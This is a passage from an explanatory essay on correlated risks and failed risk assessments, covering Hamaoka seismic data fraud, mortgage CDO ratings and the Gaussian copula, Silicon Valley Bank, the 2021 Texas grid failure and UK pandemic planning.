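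The NRA learned of the problem in February 2025, when someone reported it through a legal channel for disclosing wrongdoing at nuclear companies. It questioned Chubu Electric from May and asked in October to see the contractor's original reports. The company admitted the problem in December. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that NRA staff found the fraud had continued after their investigation began.

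The failure at Hamaoka differed from the one at Fukushima Daiichi. The risk model included the earthquake hazard, and the regulator had forced the company to take a nearby fault more seriously, which NISA never did with the trench off Fukushima. The legal channel for whistleblowers worked, and the reactors were idle throughout. But the NRA spent eight years reviewing the company's shaking estimates and approved them without looking at the simulations behind them. Chihiro Kamisawa of the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center argues in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026) that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data. That seems right for other plants too. Fifteen Japanese reactors have restarted since 2011, and a reviewer who sees only the waves a company submits cannot tell whether it chose them honestly.

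Chubu Electric withdrew its applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. In November it disciplined seven former executives (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). Japanese media reported on 1 December that the NRA's staff had placed the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was expected before the end of the year (Zhang, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026). The company still intends to reapply.

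## Mortgage securities before 2008: defaults treated as largely independent

Loan defaults are correlated hazards because a recession or a fall in house prices can push thousands of borrowers into default at once. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses of the financial crisis at $1.4 trillion. The largest category, $290 billion, came from mortgage CDOs (collateralised debt obligations). Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a debt is to go unpaid, had given many of these securities their top grade, AAA.

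### Pooling and tranching

A bank that has made many home loans can put them in a pool, held by a separate legal entity, and sell investors claims on the borrowers' payments. Pooling alone makes these claims no safer than the average loan. To make some claims safer, the bank ranks them in layers called tranches. Holders of the junior tranche take the first losses and earn the highest interest. Losses reach the mezzanine tranche only after they have used up the junior tranche, and reach the senior tranche only after they have used up the mezzanine.

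Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate the effect of correlation with two bonds, each of which has a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default, which happens 1 per cent of the time if the defaults are independent. With a third independent bond, the most senior tranche fails only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if the bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10 per cent of the time, as often as any single bond.

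Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and its senior tranche loses money if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the tranche loses money about 4 times in 100,000. Suppose instead that each loan has a 3 per cent chance of default in nine years out of ten, and a 23 per cent chance in the tenth, when house prices fall. The average chance of default is still 5 per cent, but in the bad year more than 15 loans almost always default. The senior tranche therefore loses money nearly 1 time in 10, about 2,600 times as often as with independent defaults.

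This dependence is easy to miss. The chance that two particular loans both default is 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if they were independent, a correlation of only about 0.08. An analyst whose records all came from good years would see no dependence and would estimate the default rate at 3 per cent.

Mezzanine tranches were harder to sell than senior ones. From about 1999, banks bought them from many mortgage securities, pooled them and divided the pool into new tranches. A tranched pool of bonds or loans is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. A mortgage CDO's pool consists mainly of tranches of mortgage securities.

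In the example, a mezzanine tranche loses money if more than 10 loans default, which has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of happening in a good year and is almost certain in a bad one. Even if a bank held such tranches from fifty pools in fifty states, nearly all of them would fail together in a bad year nationwide.

### The Gaussian copula

To rate a tranche, an analyst needs to know the probability of each possible level of loss, which depends on how defaults occur together. The usual tool was a family of models called the Gaussian copula. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces it to the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek, who developed a version for company loans between 1987 and 1991. In 1997 J.P. Morgan used the same framework in CreditMetrics, a widely used system for measuring credit risk. David X. Li, who had trained as an actuary, later added the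 timing of defaults, using a technique that actuaries had applied to "broken heart" syndrome, in which the death of one spouse makes the death of the other more likely.

In a simple version, the analyst gives each borrower a score drawn from a bell curve, and a borrower whose score is too low defaults. For a 5 per cent default probability, the cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The score has two parts:

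score = √ρ × (state of the economy) + √(1 − ρ) × (the borrower's own luck).

Both parts are independent draws from the standard bell curve. The correlation parameter, ρ (rho), sets the weight of the shared part. When ρ is zero, borrowers default independently, and when it is one, they all have the same score, so either all of them default or none do. Changing ρ changes how much defaults bunch together, but not any borrower's default probability or the average loss.

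The table applies Vasicek's formula to a very large pool of loans, each with a 5 per cent default probability.

| Correlation parameter | Chance that over 15% of loans default | Chance that over 30% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 9.3% | 5.7% |

A tranche that starts to lose money at 30 per cent is about 100 times as likely to do so with a correlation of 0.3 as with 0.1. (The parameter is a correlation between scores, not between defaults. A value of about 0.25 gives two loans the same chance of defaulting together as in the example with good and bad years.)

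The journalist Felix Salmon blamed Li's copula formula for the crisis in *Wired* in 2009. That seems too harsh, because anyone who entered a high correlation would have got low ratings. MacKenzie and Spears (2013) also interviewed bank modellers for *'A device for being able to book P&L'* and found that many distrusted the copula. The more important question is why the rating agencies chose the correlation they did.

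### Where 0.3 came from

When the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) introduced its copula software in November 2001, it set the correlation between two securities backed by the same type of loan at 0.3. The sociologist MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, traced this figure through interviews. S&P already used 0.3 for two companies in the same industry, partly because it produced ratings similar to those from an older rule of thumb. Mortgage securities had defaulted too rarely for S&P to estimate their correlation reliably, so, according to one interviewee, consistency with this earlier practice influenced the choice. Moody's used a similar figure, and each agency rated between 85 and 95 per cent of all collateralised debt obligations.

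A correlation of about 0.3 looked cautious at the time. An estimate based on losses from American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 put their correlation at only 0.06. The mortgage CDOs of 2001 were also more varied than later ones, and their pools often included car loans, credit card debt and aircraft leases. S&P and Moody's still used figures close to 0.3 in 2004, when securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, commonly made up three-quarters or more of the pool.

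The agencies also divided the work between two groups. One rated the mortgage securities and gave them credit for spreading their loans across the country. The other, which rated CDOs, took those ratings as given and gave credit for diversification again. This approach suits company bonds, because a large pool averages out each company's own bad luck. But a security backed by thousands of mortgages has already averaged out most of the borrowers' individual bad luck, so its remaining risk is mainly the risk they share.

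Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one rating agency modelled the mortgages underlying the securities, out of what one of them called "intellectual curiosity". They found a correlation of about 0.8 between mezzanine tranches. But rating mortgage CDOs was not their responsibility, and they knew their method was simplistic, so they never wrote up the result. Another interviewee told MacKenzie that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to build CDOs from mezzanine tranches.

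### How far the ratings were wrong

Coval and colleagues used a simulation to test how much such errors matter. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of default over five years, and set the correlation within each pool at 0.2. The mezzanine tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6 and 12 per cent. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO and divided it the same way. The table, which omits plus and minus signs, shows how the ratings change with the assumptions. Grades from AAA down to BBB are investment grade, and C is the lowest grade.

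| Assumption | Senior tranche of a pool | Mezzanine tranche of a pool | Mezzanine tranche of the CDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Correlation of 0.4 | A | BB | B |
| Correlation of 0.6 | BBB | B | C |
| Default probability of 7.5% | AAA | B | BBB |
| Default probability of 10% | A | CCC | Below the scale |

Raising the default probability from 5 to 10 per cent halved the expected payoff of the CDO's mezzanine tranche. In an ordinary pool, the same change reduced the expected payoff of the mezzanine tranche by 8 per cent and that of the senior tranche by 0.01 per cent. These results probably understate the danger to mortgage CDOs, because the simulation kept the correlation between pools at zero, whereas in a national housing slump the pools would fail together.

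Defaults were much worse than the agencies had expected. MacKenzie compares the three-year default probabilities in S&P's software in June 2006 with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Assumed by S&P | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

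These figures cover mortgage securities but not the CDOs that banks made from them. The AAA mortgage securities had mostly avoided default by then, although many had lost their top rating. CDOs made from BBB tranches lacked the protection that the AAA securities had. A CDO typically goes into an "event of default" when the value of its pool falls below the face value of its AAA tranches. By MacKenzie's account, about 30 per cent of the mortgage CDOs issued in 2005 went into an event of default, as did over 40 per cent of those from the first half of 2006, over 70 per cent from the second half, and over 80 per cent from 2007.

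These rates are only a rough guide to how the top tranches performed, because an event of default is not the same as a missed payment to AAA investors. The consultancy Fideres estimates that mortgage CDOs from 2006 that S&P rated AAA defaulted at 5,000 times the predicted rate. If the prediction was the 0.008 per cent in S&P's software, 40 per cent of them defaulted, which is at least consistent with MacKenzie's figures.

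### What the models left out

Assessments of mortgage securities left out the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices. In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked the rating agency Fitch about its model for subprime securities. Fitch's staff said they assumed house prices would keep rising by a low or mid single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year. In the latter case, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

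When rating mortgage securities, the agencies tested the pools against very high default rates, based partly on the Great Depression, which helps explain why the AAA tranches of those securities held up. But for mortgage CDOs they relied on the correlation of 0.3 and did not work out what a national fall in house prices would do to all the mezzanine tranches at once.

Banks also treated insurance as more reliable than it was. Many kept the safest tranches of their CDOs and insured them with AIG, then the world's largest insurer, or with smaller specialist bond insurers. In August 2007 an AIG executive, Joseph Cassano, said it was hard to see any reasonable scenario in which the company would lose "one dollar" on such deals (Morgenson 2008, *The Reckoning*). AIG wrote off $33.2 billion on them and nearly went bankrupt. It had insured many banks against the same event, so this was a common-cause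 failure. TEPCO's analysts made a similar mistake at Fukushima Daiichi when they assumed that a reactor without power could draw it from a neighbouring reactor.

The losses also fell on the banks at the centre of the system. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, attribute 42 per cent of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide to mortgage CDOs, including $34.1 billion at Citigroup and $26.1 billion at Merrill Lynch. Banks could use insurance-like contracts called credit default swaps to create CDOs that tracked mortgage securities without owning any, so a single defaulting tranche could cause losses for several sets of investors.

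The CDO business probably also made the underlying loans worse. Specialist investors had previously bought most of the mezzanine tranches. Some spent up to a week studying the loan records, and they could demand changes to the pool before buying. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 per cent of new BBB tranches, and their managers had to buy assets to earn their fees. MacKenzie calls the effect on lending standards a plausible hypothesis, not an established fact. If it is right, the agencies' default records came partly from loans that had faced stricter checks than those behind the securities they were now rating.

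### How the ratings passed review

The rating agencies had little data on high-risk mortgages, and even less from periods of flat or falling prices. They also depended on fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Coval and colleagues note that these structured products brought in 44 per cent of Moody's revenue in 2006. An analyst at one agency complained in an internal message in April 2007 that its model missed half the risk of a deal, and that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

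MacKenzie nevertheless doubts that the agencies saw the danger of mortgage CDOs and ignored it for the money. He points to CDOs made from tranches of other CDOs, which were themselves backed by company debt. A single group at each agency handled both layers, and it did analyse the underlying debts, even though banks paid for those ratings too. This is good evidence that the division of work mattered, but it doesn't show that fees were harmless. The agencies had little reason to look for a problem that would have ended a profitable line of business.

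Banks' own risk departments should have caught some of this. The Swiss bank UBS lost $18.7 billion on subprime investments in 2007 and reported another $19 billion of write-downs in the first quarter of 2008, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. In an April 2008 report to shareholders, quoted by Swissinfo, the bank admitted a "lack of comprehensive subprime risk assessment". It also faulted itself for reacting too slowly to concerns across the industry, and for paying bonuses on gross revenue without formally considering whether the earnings would last.

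MacKenzie uses the same report to describe how UBS bought $20.8 billion of the safest tranches of mortgage CDOs. For $15 billion of these, traders insured the tranches and kept what remained of the interest after costs. In round numbers, such a tranche paid 0.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, the insurance cost 0.15 and the bank's internal charge for capital was 0.05. The remaining 0.05 points came to $7.5 million a year on $15 billion. Banks' risk systems could record an insured tranche as fully hedged, which allowed traders to book the profit from all future years immediately. UBS's control unit approved this for the whole $15 billion. A risk manager at another bank told MacKenzie that people had bought protection "they knew was worthless" because they were sure they would never need it.

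Even traders who expected a mortgage crisis could overlook the correlation between defaults. In late 2006 a group at Morgan Stanley had bets worth $2 billion that BBB mortgage tranches would default. To cover the cost of holding these bets, the group insured other investors against losses on about $16 billion of AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs. Those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranches that the group expected to default. The trade lost about $9 billion. MacKenzie thinks the bank would never have allowed traders in its company-debt section, who worked with correlation every day, to take such a large position.

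### Analysts who did model a fall in prices

Some analysts had considered a national fall in house prices and judged it unlikely. According to a study quoted by Econlib, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated quite accurately how much subprime investors would lose if prices fell. But they gave a probability of 5 per cent to their "meltdown" scenario, the only one that threatened any AAA tranche, and 15 per cent to a milder pessimistic scenario. On this view, analysts had considered the hazard but underestimated its probability. Löffler (2009) defends the standard risk models and argues that risk managers failed to use them or that their superiors overruled them.

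Löffler's explanation fits UBS better than Fitch, whose model could not handle falling prices at all. Even Lehman's 5 per cent probability for the meltdown, which may well have been too low, was high enough to cast doubt on the AAA ratings. Companies rated AAA by Fitch had historically defaulted 0.19 per cent of the time over ten years. If a meltdown had only a one in ten chance of making an AAA mortgage tranche default, Lehman's figure would imply a default probability of 0.5 per cent, more than twice the historical rate.

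Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) found in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* that weaker lending standards, the usual alternative explanation for the crisis, cannot alone account for the rise in foreclosures in 2007 and 2008. Better checks on borrowers would have helped, but the risk models still needed to allow for falling house prices.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023. While interest rates were low, it had taken in a large inflow of deposits and invested much of it in long-term securities, which lose value when rates rise. Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also attributes the failure to the concentration of the bank's customers and its reliance on uninsured deposits. Customers in the same industry who held more than the insured limit had similar reasons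 to withdraw their money at the same time.

Unlike the rating agencies, the bank had the relevant hazard in its model. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had breached its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money. It also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

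A bank's estimate of its losses when interest rates rise depends partly on how long it assumes deposits will stay. Suppose a bank has $90 million of deposits and $100 million of securities whose value falls by 5 per cent for each percentage point that rates rise. If rates rise by two points, the securities lose about $10 million. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and the longer they stay, the larger the gain. If the bank assumes that they behave like one-year debt, the gain is about $1.8 million and the net loss is $8.2 million. If it assumes four years for the same deposits, the gain is $7.2 million and the net loss is $2.8 million. The Federal Reserve called Silicon Valley Bank's new assumptions "counterintuitive", and rising rates normally give depositors a reason to move their money sooner.

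The bank treated its liquidity risk, the risk of running out of cash, in a similar way. It failed its own stress tests, and the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describe how the bank changed assumptions to make both risks look smaller without fully dealing with them. Staff at Hamaoka likewise chose earthquake waves that kept the result within a limit. The bank's management did not give the full board adequate information.

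US supervisors had told banks since 2011 to subject their models to "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal supervisory report for the last quarter of 2021 noted that Silicon Valley Bank was over one of its interest-rate risk limits. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the bank's failure a "textbook case of mismanagement", but also concluded that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

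## The Texas power failure of February 2021: cold that hit power plants and their fuel together

Grid operators pool power plants much as banks pooled mortgages. Any one plant may break down, but a region with hundreds of them can manage with a modest reserve if few fail at once. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled hundreds of generating units in Texas at the same time, along with much of their gas supply. More than 4.5 million people lost power in below-freezing weather, some for four days.

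The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. The grid can import little more than 1,000 megawatts (MW) from its neighbours, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor, so Texas has to meet nearly all its demand from its own plants.

### ERCOT's forecast for the winter

Before each winter, a grid operator forecasts peak demand, adds up the capacity of its power plants, and subtracts an allowance for plants that will be broken or under repair. The reserve is the remaining capacity above forecast demand. In its assessment for winter 2020–21, ERCOT (2020) counted 82,513 MW of capacity. That total included wind farms at only 19 to 43 per cent of their maximum output, depending on location.

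The table compares two of ERCOT's scenarios with what happened. The figures for February 2021 come from FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates electricity and gas trade between American states. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the grid.

| MW | Expected winter | Most extreme scenario | February 2021 |
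|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 57,699 | 67,208 | 76,819 (estimate without power cuts) |
| Capacity out of service | 8,616 | 13,953 | 34,000 (average over two days) |
| Reserve | 16,198 | 1,352 | None (power cuts of up to 20,000) |

ERCOT's extreme scenario left a reserve of only 1,352 MW, below the 2,300 MW threshold at which ERCOT thought it might have to declare an emergency. The scenario also assumed normal wind. A separate low-wind scenario removed another 5,279 MW, but ERCOT did not combine the two. FERC and NERC later combined them and found a shortage of 3,927 MW. ERCOT had given no probability for any of its scenarios and had announced that it expected to have enough supply.

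NERC (2020) repeated this conclusion in its assessment of the coming winter, which gave ERCOT a reserve margin of 49.8 per cent, more than three times the benchmark. According to slides NERC presented after the power failure, it had also identified a heightened risk for ERCOT in extreme weather in the same assessment.

Demand exceeded ERCOT's extreme scenario by about 9,600 MW, and outages exceeded it by about 20,000 MW. The outage figures are not quite comparable, because ERCOT's allowance did not cover wind farms. Wind supplied an average of 3,100 MW during the three days of power cuts, about 4,000 MW less than ERCOT's standard assumption but more than the 1,791 MW in its low-wind scenario. Most of the unexpected loss came from other plants, mainly those that burn gas, although the state's governor, Greg Abbott, at first blamed wind and solar power.

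### Frozen plants, frozen wells and power cuts

Power plants in warm states are often built with their pipes and instruments exposed to the weather. Apart from ice on wind turbine blades, the most common problem was frozen instruments and sensing lines, the thin water-filled tubes that connect the instruments to the boiler. When the water in a sensing line freezes, the instrument gives a false reading, and the control system may shut down a plant that is working normally. One Texas coal unit stopped while producing 577 MW because frozen lines falsely indicated too much water in its steam drum.

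FERC and NERC attribute about 48 per cent of ERCOT's outages to freezing. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, 81 per cent of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures within the plants' stated design limits. Those limits often did not account for freezing rain or for wind, which carries heat away from pipes.

The cold also reduced the fuel supply. Gas wells bring up small amounts of water, which can freeze and block the flow. Icy roads stop trucks from emptying the water tanks at the wells, and when the tanks are full the wells shut down automatically. At its lowest, Texas gas production was 70 per cent below its January average, while households were burning more gas for heat. Pipeline companies build mainly for customers who pay for guaranteed capacity, but of the gas-fired units that lost output for lack of fuel, only 29 per cent had firm contracts for both the gas and its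 transport.

At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT began ordering local utilities to disconnect customers. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and generators eventually disconnect to avoid damage. The frequency stayed below the danger level for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, another 17,000 MW of generation could have disconnected, perhaps blacking out the whole grid.

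The power cuts prevented this, but they also reached the gas industry. Utilities spared hospitals and police stations, but most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of protected sites. When these facilities lost electricity, power plants lost more of their fuel. Loss of power caused 23.5 per cent of the fall in gas production over the whole cold spell, though nobody knows how much of this came from deliberate cuts and how much from storm damage to power lines. The cuts made the fuel shortage worse but did not start it, since about 60 per cent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems already had them before the cuts began.

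The utilities planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody went without power for long, but their plans did not cover cuts of 20,000 MW. They had to spare critical customers, and were also supposed to keep a quarter of demand connected so that it could be cut automatically if the frequency collapsed. That left too few circuits to rotate, so some homes had no power for days.

Neighbouring grids to the north and east also lost many plants, but they could import nearly 13,000 MW from regions with milder weather. Their power cuts lasted only a few hours.

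FERC and NERC cite at least 210 deaths as of July 2021. The state health department later raised its count to 246, most from hypothermia. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 deaths, with a range of 426 to 978, by comparing all deaths in Texas that week with the number normally expected. The BuzzFeed estimate is probably closer to the truth, because a death certificate may list a heart attack or lung disease without mentioning that the person had no heating or no power for an oxygen machine.

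### Why ordinary outages were a poor guide

ERCOT based its extreme outage figure on outages during weekday mornings in the three previous winters. It took the 95th percentile, the level exceeded only 5 per cent of the time, and added some fuel shortages that plants in north Texas had in January 2018.

Three winters contain about 190 weekday mornings, so the 95th percentile leaves out roughly the worst ten. A freeze lasting four or five days would fall entirely within those ten. Even if one of the three winters had included a storm as bad as the one in 2021, the 95th percentile would barely have changed.

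ERCOT also took its extreme demand from the winter of 2011, when a severe freeze struck Texas, but its outages from three later winters of ordinary breakdowns. It therefore left out the outages during the 2011 freeze, when about a third of its fleet was out of service at the worst point. Losing a third of the 82,513 MW counted for 2020–21 would have left about 55,000 MW, less than ERCOT's forecast for a normal winter peak and about 12,000 MW short of its extreme forecast. This calculation is crude because many owners had improved their plants since 2011, but it would have been a better starting point than the outages ERCOT used.

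A larger reserve of the same kind of plant would have helped less than expected from the figures, because the new plants would have faced the same cold and competed for the same gas. Operators had received advice on how to model such simultaneous failures. In 2014 NERC recommended that winter assessments include the loss of varying amounts of gas-fired generation. In 2019 FERC and NERC recommended modelling scenarios without the plants known to fail in cold weather.

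### The warnings of 1989 and 2011

By 28 January 2021, ERCOT's meteorologist was warning colleagues that the coming cold could resemble that of 2011. Texas had also had a comparable freeze in December 1989, when ERCOT first ordered rotating power cuts. Afterwards, the state's utility commission advised plant owners on how to prepare for cold weather. FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) found that the advice was not mandatory, that owners gradually stopped following it, and that many of the plants that had failed in 1989 failed again in 2011.

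In February 2011, 193 of ERCOT's generating units failed or lost output over two days, and power cuts affected 3.2 million customers. The cuts also disabled pumps and compressors in the gas fields. Among the producers surveyed, loss of power caused 29 per cent of the production losses in one gas basin and at least 27 per cent in another. One producer, Occidental, had signed up its sites for a scheme in which large customers agree to have their power cut in an emergency, and ERCOT cut power to those sites.

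The FERC and NERC investigators thought many of the necessary repairs would not be unduly expensive. They recommended better insulation, heating for exposed pipes, wind breaks, training and a review of which gas sites needed protection from power cuts. In June 2012, FERC staff wrote to NERC to ask about progress towards a winterisation standard (FERC, *Follow-up Actions in Response to August 16, 2011 Joint Report*, 2012). The industry objected. One comment submitted to NERC (2012) argued that federal law left the adequacy of supply to the states, and that in states with competitive markets, the market operator should address winterisation costs in its rules.

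In Texas's competitive market, ERCOT paid power plants mainly for the electricity they sold, not for being available. NERC published a voluntary guideline, but FERC did not approve a mandatory standard until 2021, and it did not take effect until April 2023.

High prices during shortages gave power plant owners only a limited reason to prepare for the cold. The price in Texas could rise to $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and at that price a 500 MW plant would take in about $324 million over three days. But prices rise that high only when many other plants fail, so an owner who expected the others to prepare had little to gain from doing the same. A well-insulated gas plant might also have no gas. Gas producers had even less reason to spend money on preparation, because they could later sell any gas that a frozen well left in the ground. Customers bore most of the harm. Economists at the Federal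 Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

Starting the winter after the 2011 failure, ERCOT and the regional reliability body visited 75 to 80 generating units a year, and fewer plants had frozen instruments in later cold spells. But inspectors could more easily check whether a plant was following its winter plan than whether the plan was adequate. For winter 2020–21, 96 per cent of the owners and operators surveyed declared that they had prepared. About 82 per cent of those who submitted a declaration then had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. The pandemic had also forced ERCOT to inspect plants remotely and cancel its winter drills for power cuts.

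### New rules and new ways of counting plants

Texas passed a law in June 2021 that requires power plants to prepare for weather emergencies and submit to inspections. An October 2021 rule required them to protect components vulnerable to freezing and to deal with the previous winter's failures by 1 December. The law also created a committee to map the gas and power facilities that depend on one another. Gas sites can get protection from power cuts only if they are prepared to run in severe weather. The state's gas regulator did not adopt a detailed weatherisation rule until August 2022.

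ERCOT changed its assessments more slowly. In 2021 it added harsher scenarios, including some that its vice-president Woody Rickerson said had only a "very remote possibility" (T&D World's *ERCOT Predicts Record Texas Electricity Demand for Summer*). Yet the highest demand in its next winter assessment was 72,772 MW (S&P Global, 2021), about 4,000 MW below the estimate for the previous February. The assessment did show, though, that its most extreme combinations of conditions could lead to power cuts (S&P Global, 2021). In late 2023 ERCOT replaced the seasonal reports with monthly ones that estimate the probability of a shortage in each hour.

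Other operators changed how much capacity they credit to each plant. Under the usual method, a plant that breaks down 5 per cent of the time counts for 95 per cent of its capacity. A newer measure, effective load-carrying capability, is the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that would prevent shortages as well as the plant does. Suppose 10,000 MW of gas plants are 95 per cent available on an ordinary day but only 70 per cent in extreme cold. If nearly all shortages occur in extreme cold, those plants count for about 7,000 MW under the newer measure, compared with 9,500 MW under the usual method.

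PJM, which runs the largest American grid, adopted a version of this measure for the year beginning in June 2025. It credited simple gas turbines with 62 per cent of their capacity and nuclear plants with 95 per cent. The method directly addresses the fault in ERCOT's assessment, but PJM's winter results depend heavily on a few storms. They may therefore underrate plants that have since improved, and they cannot account for types of storm missing from the records.

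### Winter Storm Elliott and later cold spells

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022 and caused many of the same failures. At the worst point, unplanned outages removed about 90,500 MW of generation. Utilities in the south-east, including the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, ordered power cuts totalling about 5,400 MW. Federal investigators found that about 80 per cent of the freeze-related outages again occurred at temperatures above the plants' stated minimum operating temperatures. The mandatory federal standard had not yet taken effect, so winter preparation still depended mainly on voluntary advice, which again failed to prevent widespread outages.

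Texas's weatherisation rules had applied for a year when Winter Storm Elliott arrived. The state ordered no power cuts during the storm, although demand reached about 74,000 MW and exceeded ERCOT's forecast. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules work, because the cold in Texas was shorter than in 2021 and brought much less snow and ice. ERCOT also avoided cuts in January 2024 and February 2025, when demand rose above 78,000 and 80,000 MW respectively. Weatherisation probably helped, but by then Texas also had many more batteries and solar farms, and neither cold spell was as severe as the one in 2021.

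In late January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought heavy ice to much of the South. ERCOT again avoided rotating outages. More than a million homes and businesses across the region still lost power, mainly because ice brought down local power lines, which insulating power plants cannot prevent.

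## British pandemic planning before Covid-19: influenza stood for every pandemic

Unlike ERCOT, which had planned for a milder freeze than the one it got, the British government had planned for a pandemic that would kill more people than Covid-19 did. From 2005 its risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. The 2019 assessment allowed for 820,000 deaths from influenza, but only 200 from any other new infectious disease. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, even with lockdowns and vaccines.

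### One scenario for each risk

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the assessments. Until 2019 it produced both a National Risk Assessment, which covered emergencies inside the country over the next five years, and a National Security Risk Assessment, which covered broader threats over the next 20 years. It then merged them under the second name. The assessments are classified, but since 2008 the government has published a version called the National Risk Register. The fullest public account of the method is Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which the retired judge Heather Hallett chairs.

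Officials began with a list of risks. For each one, the responsible department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event. Officials then estimated each scenario's likelihood and impact and plotted them on a grid. National and local planners used the results to decide what to prepare for.

To get onto the list, a scenario had to be likely enough, which in 2014 and 2016 meant at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. It also had to represent other events of its kind, so that preparing for it would prepare the country for them too. Only two infectious disease scenarios met both requirements.

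| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The smaller scenario was based on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease that spread to many countries but caused only one confirmed infection in the UK. The Department of Health used SARS as its only model, even though an expert committee had told it in 2013 that another outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely.

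A coronavirus pandemic was likely enough to be included, but it was missing because officials applying the second test assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. Two deadly new coronaviruses had appeared in the 18 years before Covid-19, SARS in 2002 and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) in 2012. Even if only one such virus in 1,000 went on to cause a pandemic, the chance of a coronavirus pandemic within five years would be about 1 in 1,800, eleven times the minimum for inclusion. The grid already showed a pandemic at the top, so readers had little reason to think that one was missing.

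The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have caught the error, but they relied on the same assessment. Scotland published its own version in 2018, which mostly replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones. The flaw in the risk assessment therefore left all four governments with the same gap, a common-cause failure.

### Plans for a disease that nobody could stop

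The two scenarios also differed in their assumptions about countermeasures. Officials estimated the deaths from a huge influenza pandemic without any countermeasures, because they thought the effect of countermeasures was too hard to predict. For other new diseases, they assumed a small outbreak that basic contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected) would bring under control. The assessments therefore had no scenario for a huge pandemic that a government might be able to slow.

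The government's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, was for influenza. Its planning assumptions were that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5 per cent of those people would die, which means up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The strategy stated that stopping a new virus from spreading would almost certainly be impossible, and set planners the aim of coping with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. It mentioned advice to stay at home and wash hands, but relied on people following it voluntarily. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, later called it "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic".

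Officials believed the influenza strategy would work for other diseases too, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But the country had very little of what it would need to slow a pandemic. Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious diseases, planned to test and trace a few hundred people at most. England had eight specialist beds for dangerous airborne infections. The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of a pandemic or of the response to it. Nobody in government had worked out when a lockdown might be justified or what it would achieve.

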